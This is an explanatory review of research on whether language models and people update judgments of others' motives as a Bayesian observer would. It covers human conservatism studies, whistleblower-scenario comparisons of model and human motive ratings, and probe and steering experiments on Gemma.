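# Do language models update their views of people's motives as a Bayesian observer would?

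## Bayesian updating about another person's motives

A language model learns much about what people usually want by training to predict the next word in a large body of text. If a prompt then describes a person whose choices don't fit the usual pattern, the model's answers about that person can change even though its weights, the numbers that store what it learned, stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

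This section is about whether language models' answers about motives shift by the right amount in response to evidence. Motive attribution is a judgment about why someone acted, such as out of duty, self-interest or a wish to harm. The standard of comparison is a Bayesian observer, an ideal reasoner who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a prior opinion. Psychologists developed most of the relevant tools while studying people, so research on people comes up early.

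Suppose everyone on a small team thinks of the colleague who draws up the weekend rota as generous. One week she keeps the easy shift and gives somebody else the bad one, and nobody makes much of it. She does the same for the next four weeks. At some point it becomes strange to go on calling her generous. When that happens depends on how sure her colleagues were to begin with, and on how often a generous person would end up doing the same thing.

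### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability an observer gives to each possible motive before seeing the behavior. Here it might be 0.9 for "generous" and 0.1 for "selfish", or odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice if a given motive were the true one. The posterior is the probability of each motive once the observer has taken the choice into account. With only two motives in play, the arithmetic is easiest in odds:

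posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the choice is under one motive than under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however unpleasant the choice looked. The observer therefore needs to know how often both selfish and generous people take the easy shift. If both take it equally often, seeing someone take it gives the observer no evidence about that person's motive.

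On a logarithmic scale, the multiplication becomes addition, so each new choice adds its log likelihood ratio to the running log-odds. This is valid only if the choices are independent once the motive is known. If the colleague had a sick parent for the whole five weeks, for example, her five choices share a cause and should count for much less than five independent ones.

### From motives to choices

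To get a likelihood, the observer needs some account of how motives turn into choices. The usual one is noisy-rational choice: people mostly pick what serves their aims best, but not always. In symbols,

P(choice | motive) ∝ exp(β × utility)

where utility is a number for how much the option is worth to someone with that motive. Dividing by the total over all available options makes the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter β sets how closely behavior follows the motive. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows she picks her best option almost every time.

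Suppose a selfish colleague values the easy shift 1.39 units more than a fair split, and a generous one values it 0.85 units less. With β at 1, the selfish colleague takes the shift with probability 0.8 and the generous one with probability 0.3, a likelihood ratio of 2.67. Halving β changes the probabilities to 0.67 and 0.40 and lowers the ratio to 1.69. At β = 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The same act is therefore weaker evidence of a person's motives if she chooses erratically (low β) than if she chooses consistently.

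A choice also tells an observer nothing about preference when the situation forces it. *The Child as Econometrician* applies this rule to experiments in which children watched a toy squirrel pick five objects of the same kind, such as red circles, and then guessed what the squirrel liked. When the pool held only red circles, the squirrel had to pick them whatever it preferred, so its choices were not evidence of what it liked. Five red circles in a row were good evidence that it preferred them if the pool also held blue flowers.

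The noisy-rational rule is a convenient simplification, and its users know it is false in detail. Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that designers of interactive systems commonly assume people are rational with some randomness, although psychologists have documented systematic departures from rationality since the 1970s. An allowance for randomness doesn't capture these departures. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that this person wants to smoke.

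In the paper's example, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that allows for temptation assigns probability 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A model that doesn't allow for it infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Both models apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their likelihoods, so a Bayesian observer's conclusion is undefined until someone specifies how the person is assumed to choose.

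### Five selfish choices

In the rota example, the observer starts at 9 to 1 in favor of "generous", so the odds on "selfish" are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Each time the colleague takes the easy shift, the observer multiplies the odds on "selfish" by 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. The first easy shift brings them to 0.296, which is a probability of 0.23. The probability rises to 0.44 after the second easy shift, 0.68 after the third, 0.85 after the fourth and 0.94 after the fifth.

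An observer who updates correctly therefore still thinks the colleague is probably generous after two selfish choices, but not after three. At least on these numbers, someone who decided she wasn't generous after one selfish choice would be overreacting, and someone who still called her generous after five would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

An experimenter who asks observers only for their final judgment can miss errors in how they update. Suppose one observer has known the colleague for twenty years and starts at odds of 99 to 1 in the colleague's favor. She updates correctly, and after five selfish choices her probability is 0.58. A second observer starts at 9 to 1 and mistakenly gives each choice only half its proper weight on the log scale. He ends at 0.56, so the experimenter could barely tell them apart.

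| Selfish choices seen | Starts at 9 to 1, full weight | Starts at 99 to 1, full weight | Starts at 9 to 1, half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

*Probability of "selfish" for three observers of the same choices.*

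### Telling a strong prior from discounted evidence

A slightly more general equation makes the difference visible:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × sum of log likelihood ratios

A Bayesian observer has a = 1 and b = 1. An observer with b below 1 underweights evidence, which psychologists call conservatism, and one with b above 1 overweights it. *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, credits this form to a 1980 paper by Grether. In the table, the old friend has b = 1 and a very lopsided prior, while the man who discounts the evidence has b = 0.5 and an ordinary prior.

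The simplest way to distinguish the friend from the man who discounts the evidence is to ask each for a probability before showing any behavior. The friend would answer 0.01 and the other man 0.10. Asking again after every choice also helps, because each selfish choice raises the friend's log-odds by 0.98 and the other man's by 0.49, whatever their priors. An experimenter can easily do this with a language model by cutting the prompt off after zero, one or two choices and asking the same question each time, whereas a single answer at the end of a long prompt can't separate the two explanations.

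Even the slope isn't enough to show that an observer is underweighting evidence. An observer might think that generous people take the easy shift 49 percent of the time, because the rota is a thankless job and everyone cheats a little. Her likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.49, or 1.63, which is almost exactly the square root of 2.67. Her updates will match the half-weight column at every step, even though she is applying Bayes' rule perfectly to what may be a mistaken view of generous people.

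An observer who thinks the colleague behaves erratically ends up with a similar belief. With β halved as above, five selfish choices take the observer who started at 9-to-1 odds only to a probability of 0.60. An experimenter therefore has to elicit the likelihoods too ("how often would a generous person do this?") or set them by stating in the task how each type of person behaves. Showing an occasional generous choice also helps, because after a fair rota the man who discounts would multiply the odds on "selfish" by 0.53, whereas the woman with the 49 percent figure would multiply them by 0.39.

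### Inverse planning as a model of people

A language model's judgments of people's motives can be compared with Bayes' rule or with human judgments. A model that matched people exactly would share any errors they make, and perfect updating might look strange beside human judgment. So it matters how closely people follow Bayes' rule.

Language models come fairly close to a Bayesian observer when inferring a person's goal. Inverse planning is the idea that people infer goals from actions by running a model of planning backwards. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this idea with animations of an agent moving through simple mazes toward one of several objects. In their model, the agent usually but not always takes the shortest route, and the parameter β sets how often. The observer combines the probability of the path under each goal with a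 prior over goals.

In three experiments, these models predicted people's judgments quite accurately. The prior over goals mattered a lot. People could interpret a sudden turn as a change of mind or as an errand on the way to somewhere else, and the experimenters needed different priors to capture these interpretations.

Reaching an object in a maze is a goal rather than a motive in any rich sense. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) came closer to studying motives by extending the same method to several agents. The task was to infer whether one agent meant to help or hinder another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box.

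Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied simple choices instead of mazes. They gave students cards showing 47 choices between bags of candy and asked them to rank the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked candy X. Their model combined the noisy-rational rule with Bayes' rule to predict the rankings.

In one worked case, a person chooses candy X over candies A and B. Each candy has a utility of 1 or 2, with a prior probability of 0.4 for the higher value. After the choice, the probability that X has the higher value rises to 0.56. It stays at 0.4 when X is in every bag on offer, and it barely changes when the person takes a bag of four candies over a bag of one, since almost anyone would do that.

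The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 when the options were candies. When they were electric shocks and the question was which ones the chooser could tolerate, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared the cards. Jern and colleagues also tried a model that used only the likelihood, which is how probable the choice would be for someone who liked X best, and ignored how probable the choice was in general. Its correlation with the candy rankings was −0.51, so the students evidently took account of alternative explanations for the choice.

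These impressive numbers measure only order, and a student who gave every card half its proper weight could produce much the same ranking. The study therefore provides good evidence that people know which choices are informative, but little evidence about whether they revise their opinions by the right amount.

### The Utility Bayesian Model

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) comes closest to the rota case because it follows beliefs about one person's social motives over many choices. In its experiments, a chooser picks between two fixed ways of paying herself and a passive stranger. An observer predicts the choice and then, in most versions, sees more choices and predicts again.

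Their Utility Bayesian Model describes the observer. It replaces the two categories "generous" and "selfish" with continuous weights for how much the chooser cares about her own payoff, the other person's payoff, falling behind (envy) and being ahead (guilt). The observer starts with a bell-shaped prior over each weight. After each choice, the observer reweights every combination of weights by the probability that combination assigned to the choice under the noisy-rational rule, then uses the result as the next prior.

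Stanley and colleagues simulated how such an observer should learn. They paired each of 63 artificial observers with each of 15 artificial choosers and ran every pair for 24 rounds. The observer's final estimate of the chooser's altruism correlated with the truth at 0.95 when the chooser was consistent and the observer began with a moderately broad prior, and at 0.80 when the chooser was erratic and the prior was narrow. A narrow prior also slowed learning, as Bayes' rule prescribes for an observer who starts out confident.

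They then had 83 people watch four preprogrammed characters and predict their choices. One character, for example, always tried to maximize its lead over the other player. A single choice rarely identified a character, because different characters often picked the same option. The model fitted people's predictions far better than its rivals. Its total error, measured as negative log-likelihood (lower is better), was 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that never learned and 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice. More than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a few fixed types also did worse, and the best of these scored about 8,470. People seem to place others on a scale of altruism rather than sort them into types, at least when they get many observations and have only two weights to track.

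This does not necessarily mean that people updated correctly. Stanley and colleagues fitted both the priors and the likelihood's noise parameter to each participant, so someone who discounted evidence would look the same in the fit as someone who thought the chooser was erratic or who began with a narrow prior. They note that the noise parameter also combines how erratic the participant thought the chooser was with how erratic the participant's own answers were. They also acknowledge that other ways of combining memory with evidence might fit. The result rules out people ignoring either their earlier impressions or new behavior, but it does not determine the weight b.

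A second experiment, in which 73 students made choices for one another and predicted one another's choices, made it possible to check whether the observers' priors were accurate. Most choosers cared about a stranger's payoff, but only about one-ninth as much as their own. Observers correctly expected self-interest to dominate. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, but choosers in this sample minded being ahead more. This part of the observers' prior was wrong, though an observer can still update correctly from a wrong prior.

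### Human underweighting of evidence

To measure b, researchers need tasks where the prior and the likelihoods are indisputable. In the classic task, an experimenter picks one of two urns with known probability, draws a marble and asks which urn it came from. The mix of colors in each urn determines the likelihoods.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually revised their probability estimates in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. The shortfall did not depend on the prior and stayed constant as data accumulated, but it shrank when each piece of evidence was less diagnostic. People also came closer to Bayes' rule when they gave their answers as odds on a logarithmic scale, so part of the apparent failure to update may come from how the experimenter collects answers. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism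 in human information processing*, summarized the early work as showing that opinion change is very orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule gives, but conservative.

*The Bayesian brain* reports a later meta-analysis in which both coefficients of the weighted equation below are less than 1, though a is close enough to 1 that the difference can be ignored, while b is clearly lower. The chapter explains this by supposing that moving an opinion away from the prior takes effort, which grows with the distance. The best compromise between accuracy and effort is then Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight given to effort. Setting λ = 1 gives the half-weight observer in the table. The derivation is neat, but it only allows people to underweight the evidence, and they also overweight it.

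Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that earlier experiments had hardly tested weak evidence. None of the more than 500 experimental treatments listed in a survey of the field used a signal that was right less than 60 percent of the time. So they showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. People made too much of signals that were right less than 60 percent of the time and too little of signals that were right two-thirds of the time or more, with the switch at about 64 percent. When signals were very weak, people treated the evidence as twice as strong as it was.

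Their fitted curve can be applied roughly to the rota if signal strength is taken to be the log likelihood ratio, an interpretation that reproduces the switching point. People would then treat a likelihood ratio of 2.67 as 2.4 and a ratio of 9 as 5. No single value of b can therefore serve as the human benchmark. A language model that overreacted to a faint hint of selfishness and underreacted to a blatant one would be making the same errors by Bayes' rule that people make with urns.

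### Changing one's mind about moral character

People might update their beliefs about other people differently from their beliefs about objects such as marbles. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, had participants predict the choices of two agents who could earn money by giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The "bad" agent would deliver an extra shock for £0.43, while the "good" one required £2.40. The experimenters matched the sequences of choices so that both agents' behavior was equally informative, and checked this with an ideal Bayesian observer, which learned about the two at practically the same rate.

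People did not, although they ended up with accurate estimates of both agents. Their beliefs about the bad agent were more volatile and, by their own report, less certain than their beliefs about the other agent. The pattern held in larger samples and with noisier agents, but not when participants learned about skilled and unskilled basketball players.

In the last experiment, with 364 people, the agents' behavior changed partway through. Participants revised their ratings of a formerly bad agent by 19 points on average and of a formerly good one by 15. They also reacted about twice as strongly when behavior got worse as when it improved.

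How quickly participants updated depended on whom they were judging, whereas the urn results showed generally slow updating. Siegel and colleagues could not attribute this asymmetry to a prior belief that people are decent, because a separate group expected the average person to fall about midway between the two agents.

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a review that covers this work, explains the learning model behind it. Each surprise changes a belief in proportion to how uncertain the belief already was, so a vague impression should change more than a firm one. In *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, people who had come to like someone, for instance because that person mimicked them, judged the person's character more kindly, but information about moral conduct then changed those judgments a good deal. Liking had much less effect on judgments that were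 already based on moral conduct. This difference was associated with how certain people were of their first impression.

By the standard of the experiment's ideal observer, the faster revision for bad agents is an error. But *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* describes the pattern as consistent with Bayesian learning by someone who believes bad people are more changeable than good ones. Such a person should be readier to revise her opinion of bad people. The shock experiments couldn't test whether bad people really are more changeable, because the agents were preprogrammed. The offenses were also mild, and Siegel and colleagues leave open whether beliefs about someone who had committed an assault would be nearly as easy to change.

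## Motives attributed after a single act

Participants in the shock experiments watched the same agent choose repeatedly. Two studies from autumn 2026 instead gave language models only one act by a stranger. In their scenario, a hospital physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Dr Bauer either tells nobody or informs the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

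Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues wrote the scenario for research on people. Each participant read one of the four endings and rated, from 1 to 6, how much they agreed with twelve statements about why Dr Bauer acted that way. Three statements covered each motive: duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), concern for others ("wanted to help others"), self-interest ("wanted to benefit themselves") and a wish to harm ("wanted to humiliate others"). Participants also judged Dr Bauer on sixteen character traits, such as honesty and loyalty.

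### Similar verdicts, different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave this questionnaire to five models and compared their answers with those of two human samples, of 125 and 742 people. Each model answered 200 times per ending for each sample, playing survey respondents of varying age, gender and student status.

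The models' ratings of character followed the human ones fairly well. Averaged by ending, they correlated with the smaller sample's ratings at 0.90 or more and with the larger sample's at 0.75 to 0.94. But a correlation over only four averages can be high even when a model misses a difference that people see. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 with one sample while giving nearly the same character rating to a Dr Bauer who stayed silent and one who went to the newspaper. People in that sample rated the Dr Bauer who went to the newspaper clearly higher, at 3.38 against 2.70.

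On motives the models and the people parted ways.

| | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Wish to harm | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +2.55 | −0.01 | −0.80 | +0.66 | +1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −1.06 | −0.20 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4o | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.73 | −0.15 | +2.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.95 | +2.15 | −2.76 | +0.49 | +2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | −0.31 | +0.26 | +0.62 |
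| gpt-oss-120b | +3.93 | +3.52 | −3.07 | −0.38 | +2.61 |

*Change in average rating when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent (smaller human sample and matching model runs).*

People rated Dr Bauer's concern for others the same whether or not the physician reported the fraud. Every model rated it higher after a report, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated the physician's wish to harm higher after a report, largely because of the newspaper ending, where their rating was 3.68, compared with 2.06 when the physician stayed silent. The models' ratings of the wish to harm in the newspaper ending ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

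People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer thought less of the physician's character. Wu and Dreher also found that this link was weaker in four of the five models. However, many of the models' ratings were at the end of the scale, which can distort this kind of comparison. Between 45 and 71 percent of each model's answers gave the maximum rating to all three statements about duty.

The comparison between reporting and silence is useful because it removes the prior. An observer who sees Dr Bauer report and one who sees Dr Bauer stay silent start from the same opinion, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

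log-odds after reporting − log-odds after silence = log likelihood ratio of reporting − log likelihood ratio of silence

Suppose 60 percent of physicians who care about others would report the fraud, and so would 60 percent of those who don't. Reporting and silence then both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither changes the observer's opinion. If the figures are 80 and 40 percent, reporting doubles the odds that Dr Bauer cares about others, and silence divides them by three.

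People's flat ratings look like the first case and the models' ratings like the second, so a more favorable prior can't fully explain why they disagree about concern for others. The act also counts as stronger evidence of that concern in the models' ratings than in people's. This argument supports a conclusion about the direction of the difference but not its size, because agreement ratings aren't probabilities and a flat average can hide people whose ratings moved in opposite directions.

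These results don't show that the models are wrong. Dr Bauer is fictional, so nobody can check the motives, and physicians who report fraud may well care more about others than survey participants suppose. Showing an error by Bayes' rule would require each model's own prior and likelihoods. Neither whistleblower study collected these, so there is no posterior to compare with the ratings. The evidence also comes from one story, and Wu and Dreher did not preregister their analysis.

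### Reading a motive before the model answers

After a language model's initial training on text, developers train it to give answers people approve of. This might teach the model not to accuse a whistleblower of malice, in which case its ratings would understate any malice it had inferred. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this by comparing a model's ratings with its internal activations.

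They used Gemma 4 12B, whose weights are public, and first checked that its ratings had the same charitable slant. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma's ratings of concern for others were 0.87 to 1.16 points above the human ones, and its ratings of self-interest were about as far below. Its ratings of a wish to harm were 0.47 to 0.97 points below the human ones across all four endings. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, however, its ratings were below the human ones on all four motives, including the two good ones.

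Four recent Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) had a similar profile. They rated a reporting physician higher than people did on concern for others and lower on self-interest and a wish to harm, though some of the gaps were small. Their ratings of duty were close to people's except in the newspaper ending, where they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher. The slant therefore isn't confined to the older models that Wu and Dreher tested.

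Wu and Shi examined Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal activations. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, such as someone telling a coach or a landlord about a problem, and changed only the sentence that stated the person's motive. For each motive, they trained a probe to distinguish the texts that stated it from all the others.

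They then ran each whistleblower question through Gemma up to the point where the model would produce its answer, a digit from 1 to 6. At that point they took two measurements. One was the probe's score. The other was the average of the six digits, weighted by the probability Gemma gave to each, which served as its rating. They put both on one scale with the help of the everyday texts:

reading = (score − average for texts stating the opposite motive) ÷ (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

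A probe reading of 1 matches a text that states the motive outright, and 0 matches a text that states its opposite. For these opposites, Wu and Shi paired concern for others with self-interest, and duty with a wish to harm. If Gemma's rating is higher than the probe reading, Gemma reports more of the motive than the probe detects, while a lower rating may mean that Gemma isn't reporting everything it represents internally.

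| Motive | Compliance department: internal | Compliance department: rating | Authorities: internal | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

*Internal readings and ratings in Gemma 4 12B, for the two endings on which Wu and Shi had registered their predictions.*

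The ratings and the probe readings are nearly the same for self-interest, and both are low for a wish to harm. For the good motives, the ratings are higher than the probe readings by about 0.5 to 0.7. Gemma's ratings for duty were higher for Dr Bauer than for people explicitly described as acting from duty.

The internal reading for concern for others was near the level of the self-interest texts, and the reading for self-interest was near the level of the concern texts. These readings don't conflict, because each probe detects the presence of one motive, and a low score means only that the probe found little sign of it. On these readings, Gemma represented some duty in Dr Bauer and not much else.

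The case against suppression is a little weaker than the case for exaggerated virtue. For a wish to harm, the ratings were 0.12 and 0.15 below the internal readings, as one would expect if Gemma were suppressing this motive in its ratings. The 95 percent intervals only just include zero. Any suppression would be small compared with the 0.24 shift in the internal reading when one added sentence gave Dr Bauer a reason for resentment.

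That sentence was one of several checks on whether the probes could detect a motive. When the scenario stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating rose too. The probe for self-interest reached only 0.57 to 0.68 when the scenario stated that motive. When Wu and Shi described Dr Bauer and Dr Schmitt as rivals for a position, Gemma's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. Gemma's answer evidently drew on something about the rivalry that the probe did not detect. A low internal reading is therefore weaker evidence that the model has not inferred a motive when the motive is self-interest than when it is a wish to harm.

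A reminder of Dr Bauer's professional duty had the reverse effect, raising the internal reading by 0.16 and the rating by 0.08. The rating was already near the top of its scale, so it had little room to rise. An experimenter who saw only the ratings might have concluded that Gemma updated conservatively, giving the reminder only half its proper weight.

Wu and Shi note that a probe reads one linear direction in the activations and can miss information that the model stores in another form. The size of a gap also depends on where the scale's zero is set, although the excess of reported virtue remained under two other choices of zero. Wu and Shi could not determine whether post-training caused the pattern, because the version of Gemma without it barely used the rating scale. That version's internal readings for a wish to harm were no higher than in the post-trained version, which does not support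 the idea that post-training erased a suspicion of malice. Running the same test on the Claude models would require access to their weights.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, applied similar methods to responsibility and blame. They trained probes for features such as whether a person acted intentionally, acted freely or could have foreseen the outcome. The probes could detect some of these features in the models' activations, and shifting the activations along them changed the models' judgments in the direction that psychological theories of blame predict. This makes it more plausible that models form usable internal estimates of people's states of mind. However, the study doesn't address motives directly, because "intention" there refers to whether a person acted deliberately, not why they acted.

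### Changing the internal signal

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's answer, so Wu and Shi also tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. For each motive, they took the average activations for texts stating it and subtracted the average for texts stating its opposite. They added a multiple of this difference when Gemma was about to answer. A multiple of 1 moves the activations by the full distance between the two averages.

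Without steering, Gemma's ratings of a wish to harm averaged 0.70 points below the human ratings. Adding 0.88 of the difference closed this gap, and adding 0.92 closed the gap for self-interest. Ratings of concern for others started 0.53 points above the human ratings and came down to match them with steering of only 0.27 in the other direction. The duty rating hardly changed until steering reached 0.8, then fell steeply, matching the human rating at 0.90 and ending 0.80 points below it at 1.

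Steering toward one motive also changed the ratings of others. Steering toward a wish to harm also raised the rating for self-interest almost to the human level, and it raised concern for others, which was already too high. At the steering strength that corrected duty, concern for others fell 0.81 points below the human rating. No single steering intervention matched the human ratings on all four motives. Gemma's activations appear to encode something closer to good and bad motives in general than four separate quantities.

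This shows that activations of this kind affect the ratings, but it doesn't validate the probes. The steering directions came from differences between averages. When Wu and Shi instead pushed along the direction their hostility probe had learned, the rating barely moved until the push was large enough to stop Gemma from answering with a digit. The pushes needed for self-interest and a wish to harm were also large, nearly the whole distance between texts that state opposite motives. Steering can bring Gemma's ratings up to the human level, but it doesn't show how Gemma would reach that level from evidence in the prompt.

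### Adding a grudge to the story

Because rating scales supply the motives, Wu and Shi used a parallel scenario from Brotzeller's research to see which motives Gemma would name unprompted. An insurance employee named Stephan learns that colleagues have misled customers and either keeps quiet or reports it. In the human study, 201 people explained in their own words why he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending.

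People named a hostile motive, such as getting back at the colleagues, in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of their answers, depending on the ending, while Gemma did so in 0 to 1 percent. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, Gemma's share rose to between 55 and 93 percent. A control sentence of the same length, about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, left it at 0 to 7 percent.

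Gemma readily attributes the act to malice when the story supplies a reason, in this case a grudge. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that its charitable answers are fixed. In Bayesian terms, the grudge mostly changes the prior, since even before anyone sees what they do, people who resent their colleagues are more likely to want to hurt them. A large shift is therefore reasonable, but we don't know whether this one was too large, because no human participants read the version with the grudge.

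When the employee with a grudge kept quiet, 69 percent of Gemma's completions named a hostile motive, compared with 61 percent when he reported internally and 55 percent when he went to the regulator. This pattern suggests that Gemma was following the stated reason more than weighing it against the act. Keeping quiet protected the colleagues he resented, so a Bayesian observer would ordinarily count it as evidence against a wish to hurt them. Silence can be hostile (he might be waiting for the trouble to grow), but it is hard to see why that would be more common than hostile reporting.

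The armchair sentence should have a likelihood ratio of 1 for every motive, but adding it changed how often Gemma's completions named duty. The share rose from 35 to 72 percent for the employee who reported internally and fell from 25 to 2 percent for the one who went to a newspaper. This suggests that free-text answers from this model are a poor way to measure small changes in its views. It doesn't strictly violate Bayes' rule, because the share of completions that mention a motive isn't a probability for that motive.

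The ratings were steadier and moved less. In the hospital scenario, the sentence about resentment raised Gemma's rating of a wish to harm by 0.20 on the rescaled measure, roughly half a point on the six-point scale. This increase was smaller than the average gap between Gemma's ratings and those of people who had read nothing about resentment.

The sentence in the grudge experiment states most of the explanation, whereas the colleagues in the weekend rota see five selfish choices and have to infer the motive. A model that responds strongly to a stated reason might still infer little from a pattern of choices.

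The free-text answers probably explain why people's ratings of concern for others were flat. When Stephan kept quiet, 53 percent of the human answers mentioned a wish to help or protect somebody, about as many as when he reported internally or to the regulator. Presumably many participants thought he was shielding his colleagues. Only 13 percent of Gemma's completions mentioned such a motive for silence, and all of them mentioned self-interest. Because people can see silence as loyalty, reporting the fraud gives them little evidence about his concern for others.

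### How rational models expect people to be

A model's answer about a motive also depends on how closely it expects people's choices to follow their aims. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this expectation in five models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems for which the researchers had people's real choices.

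When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict which gambles people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. When Liu and colleagues asked the same model about monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done.

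The effect depended heavily on whether the models reasoned step by step. When they didn't, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value dropped to 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to some of the problems seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

An observer's assumption that people are rational is part of the likelihood. In the noisy-rational rule it corresponds roughly to a high β, which makes each choice more revealing. In the rota example, doubling β from 1 to 2 raises the likelihood ratio of taking the easy shift from 2.67 to 6.1. The observer who started at 9 to 1 in favor of "generous" would then put the probability of "selfish" at 0.40 after one easy shift and 0.80 after two, instead of 0.23 and 0.44. If real colleagues are as erratic as β = 1 implies, this observer updates too strongly on each shift, even though the arithmetic is correct.

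Wu and Shi compare their finding to this one, arguing that both show models idealizing people. The comparison is loose, because an observer who assumes people are decent will be slow to call the colleague selfish for taking the easy shift, while one who assumes people are consistent will be quick to do so. A model could make both assumptions, in which case their effects would partly cancel out.

We also can't infer how high a model's β is from the gambles. Predicting that people will choose by expected value assumes both that they make few mistakes and that they take money and probabilities at face value. People depart from the second assumption in regular ways, for instance by avoiding risk when a gain is likely. A model could overlook those habits and still judge sensibly how erratic people are when they draw up a rota.

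Liu and colleagues then reversed the task and had the models infer preferences from the 47 choices between bags of candy that Jern and colleagues had shown to students. The models compared the choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues turned each model's comparisons into a ranking. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the students' at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 when the options were electric shocks. Without it, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

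These results are compatible with the failure on gambles, because people also overestimate how rational others are. GPT-4o may have matched the students by making the same assumption. The rankings don't measure how far the students or the model would revise a probability after seeing one of the choices.

Newer tests give more mixed results. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If all the players were perfectly rational and knew this about one another, they would all choose 0. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly higher against human opponents, typically about 20, than against other AI models. Against AI models, 12 of the 21 typically guessed 0, and the other nine stayed above it. A guess of 20 is right if the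 average is 30, so these models didn't answer as if people were perfectly rational. People's most common guesses lie between about 22 and 33. However, researchers have used this game in laboratories for decades, so the models may have learned how people play it from their training text.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, avoided that problem by using 121 board games, most of them newly invented. They asked models and more than 450 people to estimate how each game would turn out before anyone had played it. For games whose outcome under perfect play could be computed, people's estimates accounted for 62 percent of the variation in that outcome, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 82 percent for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimates matched people's less closely than o3's did. Collins and colleagues also found it harder to get GPT-5 to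 imitate a novice than to get o3 to approach perfect play. Estimating a game's result is different from predicting a person's choice, but these results are a reason not to assume that a stronger model will have a more realistic view of human players.

Post-training seems to be part of the explanation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of open-weight models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026). Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further toward answers people approve of. In games that people played only once, the post-trained versions predicted human choices better in 57 of 71 pairs. Their predictions were also closer to Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in these games were fairly close to equilibrium too, so in this setting a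 more idealized view of people was also more accurate.

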